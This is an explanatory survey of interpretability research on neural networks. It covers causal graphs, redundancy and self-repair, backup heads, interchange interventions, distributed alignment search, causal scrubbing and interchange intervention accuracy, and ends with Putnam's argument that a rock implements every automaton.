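Sometimes no graph has d-separations that exactly match the independences among the variables. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a list of numbers $X$, its mean $Y$, and a third variable $Z$ equal to the mean plus random noise. $Z$ is independent of $X$ given $Y$, and also independent of $Y$ given $X$, because $Y$ is computed from $X$. If a graph's d-separations matched both facts, they would also imply that $Z$ is independent of $X$ and $Y$, which is false.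 The example matters for causal abstraction because high-level variables are functions of low-level ones, as the mean is of the list, so a single graph that contains both levels will generally fail to match the independences.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post about choosing between circuits, points out that each neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below, so the same problem affects graphs of activations. Interventions avoid it. If an experimenter holds $Z$ at 0 and sets $X$ to 1, $Y$ becomes 1, which reveals the arrow. The problem mainly affects methods that infer edges from activations recorded on ordinary inputs.

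### Factored space models and causal spaces

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a set of independent sources of randomness, called factors. Every variable is a function of the factors, and its history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap, and one comes before another if its history is contained in the other's.

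In Network B, the inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$ are random and independent. The history of $p = x + y$ is $\{x, y\}$, that of $q = z$ is $\{z\}$, and the output's history contains all three inputs. So $p$ and $q$ are independent, and both come before the output. In Network A, the sum $a+b$ has the history $\{x, y\}$ even though no single unit holds it. One model can therefore include both levels of description.

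Conditioning can change a variable's history. If we know that two coins match, the history of the first coin includes both, because each result now reveals the other. In the copying example, $X$ and $Y$ are constant once $Z$ is known, so their histories are empty and the model correctly treats them as independent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that structural independence holds exactly when the variables are independent for every choice of probabilities for the factors. This excludes independence that holds only for particular probabilities. For example, with two fair coins, the result of the first is independent of whether they match, but not if the second lands heads 51% of the time.

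However, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ all have the same history before conditioning, so the model cannot show which variable is the original and which are copies. It represents the independences correctly but does not recover the arrows. Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability as a possible application but do not develop it.

The theory of causal spaces starts from probabilities instead of equations. According to *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, it defines causal effects on events and subspaces, so researchers don't have to choose variables first, and it allows cycles and continuous time. A related theory, counterfactual spaces, compares several possible worlds directly, much as an interchange intervention combines two runs. The post does not test either theory on a network.

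### Redundant causes

Interventions can also miss dependencies. In Heimersheim and Nanda's OR example, $C$ is on if $A$ or $B$ is. When both are on, removing either one alone leaves $C$ on, so removing one part at a time gives a graph with no arrows into $C$.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates what philosophers call overdetermination with the standard example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have shattered the bottle, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it.

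Network activations are continuous, so redundant parts may still have small effects. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs of 9, but its output cannot exceed 10. Removing either input lowers the output from 10 to 9, so each appears to contribute 1, although either alone would produce 9. Mueller notes that circuit discovery then discards effects below a threshold, which can leave the arrows for these small effects out of the graph.

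It is less clear how often this happens. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of parallel causes usually add up, so removing any one of them has a detectable effect. One way to look for overdetermination is to divide the effect of removing several parts together by the sum of their separate effects. The ratio is 1 if the effects add up, above 1 if the parts can replace each other, and below 1 if the parts only work together. For example, if $C$ requires both $A$ and $B$, removing $A$, $B$ or both has the same effect, so the ratio is 1/2.

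*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ratios of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples of features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. The paper interprets these ratios as redundancy, but an OR gate would give ratios above 1. Ratios below 1 could instead mean that the features depend on each other or that the measured effect levels off.

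*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* proposes another test, which compares the effect of removing a part from the isolated circuit with the effect of removing it from the full model. If the removal does much more damage in the isolated circuit, something outside the circuit probably does the same job as that part. The comparison is meaningful only if the removal does not break the model completely.

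Some circuits seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things from each of four models and repeated the search on what remained. The new circuits had almost no faithfulness. A backup could still exist if it were spread over many more edges or could only be found with different data.

### Self-repair

In the OR example both causes are active from the start, but a network can also compensate after an experimenter removes a part. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a main part that passes on the input and a backup that contributes nothing while the main part works. If the input is 5, the main part contributes 5 and the backup 0. Without the main part, the backup contributes 5, so the output stays the same. Removing only the backup doesn't change the output either. Mueller classifies this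 as preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would have broken a moment later.

The output can also hold up because a later part stops cancelling an earlier one. Suppose one part adds 10 to a token's score and a later part responds by subtracting 7. Removing the first part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this anti-erasure. They measure self-repair as

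$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect},$$

where the direct effect is what a head itself adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed attention layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes, and almost all of it came from MLP layers cancelling less than they normally do. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout during training caused backups, but this model was trained without dropout.

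Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on general text and found self-repair in several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes more than made up for the loss. Part of it came from the step that rescales the residual stream. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the contributions of the other parts grow. If the divisor falls from 10 to 9.8, a score of 20 from the other parts becomes 20.4. They roughly estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

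They argue that circuit discovery can often work despite incomplete repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest and can still be detected. Components near the threshold are more likely to be misclassified.

### Finding backups

The Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small show how much a search can miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main ones reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

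Gong and colleagues prove that a completely silent backup can look identical to an irrelevant part if the only evidence is its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice, before and after removing a chosen set $S$:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of } u \text{ with } S.$$

In McGrath and colleagues' example, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 5 when $S$ is the main part. In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell from 94% to 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of the Name Movers, not to damage in general. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal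 What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly found that compensation in a vision model depended on what the removed block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

The method needs someone to choose $S$, and it was less precise in other cases. Its rankings agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

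### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like a reaction to damage is already happening in the intact model. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal. The researchers varied this signal with a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the value for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later part supported the right answer:

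$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Suppose "own" is 2 and $\gamma$ is −3. The part contributes −1 normally, 2 when the signal is gone and 5 when the signal is reversed. The part follows the same rule throughout, although the increase can look as if a backup has switched on. With a true switch, the contribution would stay flat until the signal fell far enough, then rise.

Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. This supports the view that the parts respond steadily rather than switching suddenly, although other smooth curves might fit as well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that was checked, perhaps because swapping a signal, unlike removing it, doesn't necessarily shorten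 the residual stream.

Most of the evidence comes from one task, but Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-completion circuit. Seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. If this holds more widely, the arrows to many "backups" belong in the graph of the intact model.

The dose also explains why ablation methods can disagree. If a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to 0 gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes past the value for "false" instead of removing the signal. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons.

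### Dependence that stops halfway

Suppose $A$ switches $B$ between 1 and 2, and $C$ is on whenever $B$ is above 0. Both arrows in $A \rightarrow B \rightarrow C$ are correct, because changing $A$ changes $B$, and forcing $B$ to 0 changes $C$. But changing $A$ never changes $C$, because $B$ stays above 0. Someone who reads the graph as a chain of influence will wrongly expect to control $C$ through $A$. If they instead keep only the parts that affect $C$, they will drop $A$ and be unable to explain why $B$ is sometimes 1 and sometimes 2.

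Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder coming, ducks and survives. The boulder causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

If $B$ depends on $A$ and $C$ depends on $B$, then $C$ is guaranteed to depend on $A$ when $A$ can produce every possible value of $B$ and every path from $A$ to $C$ goes through $B$. Mueller takes these conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. The example does not meet the first condition, because $A$ cannot make $B$ equal 0. Mueller expects that neurons and heads will rarely meet either condition, because each one receives input from many parts of the network and many paths bypass it. A whole residual stream can be a bottleneck, but it is too coarse a node to explain much.

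Marks and colleagues had earlier found a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. It included a layer-3 feature for "the next item" with no arrows into it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the metric instead of the model's output. In the new graph, number detectors fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The graph also included features for numbers in citations, which may reflect the texts used more than the general mechanism. Following local dependencies can therefore explain a node, but it makes the graph larger.

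### Mueller's remedies

Mueller concludes from redundancy, preemption and non-transitive dependence that testing one component at a time produces predictable errors. The paper does not recommend giving up interventions, since other theories of causation are harder to test. It proposes several changes to how researchers use them:

- Treat an arrow as a claim about the two parts it joins, and do not assume that influence carries along a chain.
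- Keep some parts that affect later nodes but have little effect on the output. Varied data can help to filter out those that matter only for a few inputs.
- Activate parts that are off as well as removing parts that are on.
- Search for groups of parts step by step. After finding one cause, remove it and look for backups.
- Develop methods on small models with these problems deliberately built in.

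Gong and colleagues' method follows the advice about backups. Activating parts as well as removing them, as advised, is similar to combining noising with denoising, which can also show how several causes work together.

### Recovering AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, run circuit discovery once with noising and once with denoising, then compare the edges:

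- If only noising finds an edge, it belongs to an AND gate, where the receiving node needs all its inputs.
- If only denoising finds it, it belongs to an OR gate, where one input is enough.
- If both find it, it belongs to an ADDER gate, where the inputs add up.

They tested the labels on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same node. The table gives the node's remaining effect on the output, measured by KL divergence.

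| Gate | Both edges kept | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02–0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32–0.36 | 0 |

The OR result shows the pattern of redundancy that Mueller had not yet seen demonstrated. It is not fully independent evidence, because the method selects OR edges by their weak response to noising and strong response to denoising. The gates also fit the known circuit, with OR gates mostly combining heads that have the same function and AND gates combining heads that have different functions.

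Chen and colleagues then removed whole circuits of 5,000 edges and measured how well the model still completed names. Lower accuracy means the circuit captured more of what the model uses.

| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Edge attribution patching | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over edges | 21% | 11% | 11% |

Most of the improvement came from denoising, but circuits found by denoising alone reproduced the model's behaviour less well. Combining denoising with noising kept faithfulness about as high as with noising alone, and made it higher for edge attribution patching. Using both at most doubles the computation a search needs.

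The labels depend on the two searches returning circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges will be missing from the denoising circuit and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore use the same number of edges in both circuits. They also acknowledge that the method does not capture XOR gates, which are on when exactly one input is on. Changing one input flips an XOR gate whether both inputs start on or both start off, so both searches find its edges and the method labels them ADDER.

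The method addresses redundancy more directly than the other three problems, but it can still miss a silent backup. Suppose the contrasting input in McGrath and colleagues' example is 0. The backup then outputs 0 in both runs, so copying its output in either direction changes nothing. Denoising would reveal the edge from the input to the backup, because the backup would receive 5 while the main part still contributed 0, but the edge from the backup to the output would remain hidden.

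Determinism does not prevent this method from working, because the method changes activations instead of testing for conditional independence. But non-transitive dependence is still a problem. If $A$ only switches $B$ between 1 and 2, $C$ stays on under both noising and denoising, so neither search finds the arrow from $A$ to $B$ unless the researcher measures $B$ itself.

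## Testing a hypothesised algorithm by swapping activations

In circuit discovery, researchers first find locations in a network and then work out what those locations compute. Alternatively, they can start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that might hold the algorithm's variables, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

### Interchange interventions

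The standard way to test whether a place in the network encodes a variable of the algorithm is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where experimenters use the algorithm to predict the output. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace the activations at that place with those from a run on another input, the source. They also run the algorithm on the base, with the variable set to the value it has on the source. The test succeeds if the network and the algorithm give the same output.

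Take Network B, whose hidden units are $p = x+y$ and $q = z$, with the base 1, 2, 3 and the source 7, 1, 1. In the algorithm $(a+b)+c$, the variable $S = x+y$ is 8 on the source, so the prediction is 8 + 3 = 11. In $a+(b+c)$, the variable $T = y+z$ is 2 on the source, so the prediction is 1 + 2 = 3. The network can produce these outputs:

| Units copied from the source | Network B's output |
|---|---|
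| None | 6 |
| $p$ | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| $q$ | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Both | 8 + 1 = 9 |

Copying $p$ gives 11, as $(a+b)+c$ predicts, and none of the swaps gives 3. Copying any single rotated direction instead gives an output between about 3.7 and 11.3.

A poorly chosen pair of inputs can hide this difference. With the source 4, 5, 6, one algorithm predicts 9 + 3 and the other 1 + 11. Both make 12, and so does the network when the experimenter copies $p$. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the outputs agree:

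$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[N_{\text{swap}}(b,s) = A_{\text{swap}}(b,s)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of base and source pairs, $N_{\text{swap}}$ is the network's output after the swap, $A_{\text{swap}}$ is the algorithm's, and the bracket is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are digits from 0 to 9 and $D$ contains every possible pair, $(a+b)+c$ scores 100% on Network B with $S$ at $p$. The other algorithm scores 6.7% with $T$ at $p$, and 10% with $T$ at $q$ or at both units. All of its matches are coincidences. Coincidences are much more common when the only possible answers are yes and no, so a wrong algorithm can easily score 50% or more in that case.

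Because the new activations come from a real run, the experimenter doesn't need to know how the network encodes the number 8. The state produced by the source stands for the value that the algorithm assigns to that source. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues also note that IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. Only pairs of different inputs therefore provide evidence about internal structure.

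### Distributed alignment search

A researcher can try every location in a network with two hidden units. In larger networks, researchers initially searched through groups of neurons, which was slow and required them to assume that each variable had its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a training procedure called distributed alignment search (DAS).

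Their example is a version of the earlier model whose two hidden neurons hold its inputs rotated by 20 degrees. It outputs "true" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. For the inputs 0, 1 the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, and for 1, 1 they hold 0.60 and 1.28. Suppose the candidate algorithm stores the first input in a variable. Copying that variable from the run on 1, 1 into the run on 0, 1 should change the answer to "true". But copying the first neuron's value gives a total of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "false". If the experimenter rotates the neurons back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate and rotates forward again, the total is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

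DAS learns such a rotation. Let $R$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, and let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations on the base and the source. The swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + R\,(R^{\top}h_s - R^{\top}h_b).$$

$R^{\top}h$ gives the coordinates of $h$ along the chosen directions. The formula replaces the base's coordinates with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to those directions unchanged. Training adjusts $R$ to minimise

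$$\sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\big(N_{\text{swap}}(b,s),\, A_{\text{swap}}(b,s)\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives high probability to the output that the algorithm predicts. The network's weights and the algorithm's rules stay fixed throughout.

The first experiments used the equality task described earlier, which compares two pairs of objects. Geiger and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on this task and looked for two variables, each representing whether one of the pairs matched. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%. The best alignment with groups of neurons scored 60%, and the neurons closest to the learned directions scored 73%. By the third layer, DAS was near the chance level of 50%. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training data. Even so, DAS stayed near chance in the first layer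 when the hypothesised algorithm had a variable for the identity of the first object.

A location can get a perfect score for a variable it doesn't store. In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. A variable for whether the first word implies the second had an IIA of 100% at layer 9. But the team could split that variable's subspace into one part for each word, with scores of 97% to 98%. BERT was storing the two words there, and later layers could still compute the relation between them. Similarly, copying $a$ and $b$ together in Network A sets $a+b$, although no hidden unit adds them. In the equality network, however, the team could not split the subspace for "the first pair matches" to recover the identity of the first object.

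### Choosing the size of the subspace

The researcher must choose $k$, the number of directions to copy. If $k$ is too small, the swap transfers only part of the variable. In an equality network with 16 neurons per layer, the IIA for the two-variable algorithm rose from 88% to 97% to 100% as $k$ increased from 1 to 2 to 8. If $k$ is too large, the swap also transfers information that the variable should not contain. Testing every $k$ for a layer with 1,024 dimensions would in principle require 1,024 separate searches.

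Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, avoid this with Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. After rotating the activations, it gives coordinate $i$ a weight between 0 and 1:

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the boundaries of the variable's subspace, and the function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A weight of 0.7 mixes 70% of the source's coordinate with 30% of the base's. With boundaries at 0 and 20 and $\beta = 5$, coordinate 15 has a weight of 0.70 and coordinate 25 has a weight of 0.27. Lowering $\beta$ to 1 changes these to 0.99 and 0.01. Training lowers $\beta$ gradually, so the boundaries can move at first and become sharp by the end.

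Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompts asked it to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and it was right 85% of the time. Four candidate algorithms all solve the task perfectly but use different variables:

| Variable in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% | About 50% |
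| That, and whether it is below the upper price | 86% | About 50% |
| The midpoint between the prices | 70% | About 60% |
| The pair of prices as a single range | 72% | About 60% |

The last column is needed to interpret the others. The midpoint's score of 70%, for example, is only about 10 points above what a random rotation achieves. The successful alignments also worked in new conditions. One that Wu and colleagues trained with prices of 5.49 and 8.49 scored 95% with prices of 2.51 and 5.51. The two-variable alignment still scored 83% when irrelevant text came before the question, or when the answers were "True" and "False".

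The same search on a model with random weights scored up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. Its score fell to 0% in the new conditions. The transfer tests are therefore stronger evidence than the original scores. A low score is less conclusive, because a rotation can miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a variable and checks that the output changes as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from 2022, works the other way round. The experimenter makes every replacement that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right, and then checks whether the behaviour survives. The hypothesis matches each node of a small graph to a node of the network, and the test works back from the output:

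1. For a part of the network that matches a variable, use its activation on another random input for which the variable has the same value.
2. For a part that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, use its activation on any random input.
3. Do the same for the inputs to each matched part, back to the start of the network.
4. Compare the performance of the scrubbed network with the original.

Suppose the hypothesis for Network B is that $p$ holds $x+y$. On the input 1, 2, 3, the experimenter may replace $p$ with its value from the input 0, 3, 8, because the first two numbers also add up to 3. The output stays at 6. If the hypothesis is instead that $p$ holds $y+z$, the experimenter may use the value of $p$ from 7, 1, 4, because the last two numbers add up to 5 in both inputs. Then $p$ becomes 8 and the output changes to 11, so the hypothesis fails.

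The test is demanding because it makes all these replacements in the same run and gives one score for the whole hypothesis, including the claim that nothing else matters. Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The first was about which heads mattered for the output, and the other two were about how those heads got their information. Testing the first claim with one of the other two preserved 88% or 84% of the model's performance, depending on which was added, and testing all three together preserved 72%.

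The team also tested the usual account of induction heads, in which they continue repeated text by finding an earlier copy of the current word and predicting the word that followed it. In a two-layer model, this account preserved only 35% of performance. Several additions to the account, such as letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens, raised this to 86%.

Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, because they permit the same replacements. It can also score an incomplete hypothesis too highly. If the hypothesis omits heads that suppress a heuristic, and that heuristic happens to be right on every test input, scrubbing those heads improves performance and hides the omission. One member of the team later wrote that the method "makes your explanations look bad", and attributed this to flaws in the explanations. In another comment,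 a project member admitted being confused about what the percentages mean.

### How Llama adds six months to August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) combined DAS with a test to distinguish between two algorithms. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that language models represent months as points on a circle, so the model might find the answer by moving six steps around it. Or it might add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then convert 14 to February.

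They first ran DAS separately for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. At the last token, the IIA for both inputs was above 95% just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the IIA for the answer rose to 100%. The results were similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

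This shows where the calculation happens, but not which algorithm the model uses, because both algorithms take a month and a number and produce a month. The deciding experiments swapped activations between tasks. If the model uses ordinary addition, copying the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February. These swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they succeeded about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

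In the other direction, copying activations from "six months after August" into a sum should make the model answer 14. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both correspond to March. A calculation done only modulo 12 would not have distinguished them.

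The swaps also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. On questions about months that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of swaps into a sum still produced the correct total (30 in this example). The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP. The neurons form groups that track the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10, much as the last digit of a number repeats every 10. They could steer answers about months, weekdays and hours with directions learned only from ordinary sums, but had to amplify these features tenfold, which suggests that the features do not control the later steps on their own.

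### One variable at a time

Feucht and colleagues aligned each variable separately, as most studies do. A high score is then evidence that some location affects the output in the way that variable would. It doesn't show that the locations for several variables work together as the graph requires. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* defines IIA for each variable and requires a score of 100% on every variable for a perfect match.

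Even that is not enough if the experimenter never changes two variables together. Consider an algorithm that computes $S = x+y$ and $T = y+z$, then outputs $S + T - y$. In Network A, whose hidden units are $a=x$, $b=y$ and $c=z$, let $S$ correspond to $a$ and $b$, and $T$ to $b$ and $c$. The base is 1, 2, 3:

- Taking $S$ from 7, 1, 1 predicts 8 + 5 − 2 = 11, and the network gives 7 + 1 + 3 = 11.
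- Taking $T$ from 4, 5, 6 predicts 3 + 11 − 2 = 12, and the network gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12.
- Taking both predicts 8 + 11 − 2 = 17, but the network gives 14 or 18, depending on which source supplies $b$.

Swapping either variable alone gives a score of 100% over all inputs. But the two variables share $b$, so the algorithm as a whole is not a constructive abstraction of the network, and only swapping both together reveals this.

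Swapping several variables at once takes more computation because each variable needs its own source input. The hand-built equality network in *Causal Abstraction* has 81 times as many possible swaps for both variables together as for one. The search for an alignment also becomes harder; in Alpaca, aligning two variables lowered the scores slightly at several positions. Contrary to the usual practice, DAS aligned both variables of the trained equality network together.

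Arrows between intermediate variables need a further test, because IIA compares only outputs. Suppose an algorithm has the chain $M \rightarrow N$. Swapping $M$ and $N$ separately shows that each affects the output, but not that $M$ does so through $N$. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) defines a recursive interchange intervention that can test the arrow. The experimenter swaps $M$ in one run, records the resulting activations for $N$, and copies only those into another run. The output should then change as the algorithm predicts.

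### What a partial score means

Trained networks rarely reach 100%, and Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that passes 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. Very different situations can produce this score:

- The algorithm is exactly right for 84% of inputs, and a swap succeeds only if both inputs are among them, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.70.
- The algorithm is right for every input, but noise ruins 30% of the swaps.
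- In a task with two equally likely answers, the algorithm predicts 40% of swaps correctly and half of the rest agree by chance.

Someone could rely on the algorithm for most inputs in the first case, but the average does not show which case applies.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs on which an algorithm works. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly and connect two of them if swapping activations between them succeeds in both directions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

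They tested this on a GPT-2 small they had fine-tuned to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each of the three is true half the time. At one location, a variable for the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. The method divided the inputs by whether "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was true, and swaps worked well within each group but badly between them. A location that held only $o_3$ would produce this pattern. If the three values are independent, it would also have an IIA of 81%, close to the observed 78%.

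The partial score came from a correct variable with the wrong label. Repeating the procedure led to an algorithm that first combines $o_1$ and $o_2$, then combines the result with $o_3$. The method ruled out "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)", even though it gives the same answers as this algorithm on every input.

Li and colleagues examined how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds an item in a list of ten short descriptions. The hypothesis that it uses the description's position worked for the first three positions and the last, but mostly failed for those in between. Only 24% of all pairs of inputs were connected. A classifier using the model's own features picked out a group of new inputs with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 98%, so the boundary also held beyond the original sample.

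A third case shows that a high score within a group can be uninformative. A variable for the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping activations between two English-speaking cities should leave the language unchanged, so a swap that had no effect would also pass. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. They acknowledge that they mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable, and that errors may accumulate in hypotheses with more.

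Another response is to combine several algorithms, as Pîslar and colleagues did for sums. They also tried this on GPT-2 small with 64 short logical expressions. With no failed swaps, single algorithms explained at most about half of the expressions, while some combinations explained 75% or 88%. Earlier studies had looked for the largest set of inputs on which one algorithm never failed, but a single bad swap could exclude an otherwise good set. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let the researcher choose how many failures to accept. Their method assigns inputs to algorithms according to how well the swaps work, so some of the improvement may come from this extra freedom. Testing on new inputs, as Li and colleagues do, would help to check this.

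### How certain is the score?

Researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample of swaps, so the score also has a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as the average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. For $n$ independent random swaps, the true value lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured score with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a measured 90% could be anything from about 86% to 94%. A margin of one point would take about 18,400 swaps.

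This formula assumes that the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good will tend to overstate it. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher checks the score. One version needs fewer swaps when the results vary little. In a test on a classifier of handwritten digits, it needed 64 swaps to establish that one explanation's accuracy was at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler version.

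The explanation in that test was a smaller network that kept 256 of a layer's 512 units. The estimated accuracy was 99% when each of those units had a 10% chance of being part of a swap, and 69% when the chance was 50%. Both figures describe the same explanation, so an IIA means little unless the researcher also reports how they chose the swaps. Asiaee adds that the guarantees cover only the estimate. Testing more swaps gives a more precise measure of how often an algorithm's predictions hold, but doesn't establish that the algorithm captures the right causal structure.

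## Whether any network can be matched to any algorithm

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) supports a candidate algorithm only if a wrong algorithm would have scored lower. A wrong algorithm may score just as high if the alignment map, which translates activations into coordinates for the algorithm's variables, is flexible enough to make any algorithm fit. Philosophers faced the same problem decades earlier, when they asked what makes a physical object a computer.

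### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an early account of when a physical object performs a computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, his account requires only a mapping from the object's physical states to the computation's states, such that changes in the object mirror the steps of the computation. *Computation in Context* (2024) describes this relation as an isomorphism between the computation and groups of physical states.

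In 1988 Putnam argued that this makes computation trivial, because even a rock would perform every computation of a certain kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, $A$ and $B$, and the rock imitates it from 12:00 to 12:07:

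1. Divide the time into seven one-minute intervals, and let $s_1$ to $s_7$ be the sets of exact physical states that the rock passes through in each.
2. Note that these sets do not overlap. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice.
3. Let $a$ mean "in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$", and let $b$ mean "in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$".
4. Map $a$ to $A$ and $b$ to $B$.

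The rock now goes through the sequence $ABABABA$, as the automaton does. It can be matched to any other automaton without inputs by grouping the intervals differently. Putnam was arguing against the view that having a mind consists in running the right program. If a rock runs every program, that view implies that the rock has a mind.

### Chalmers' reply

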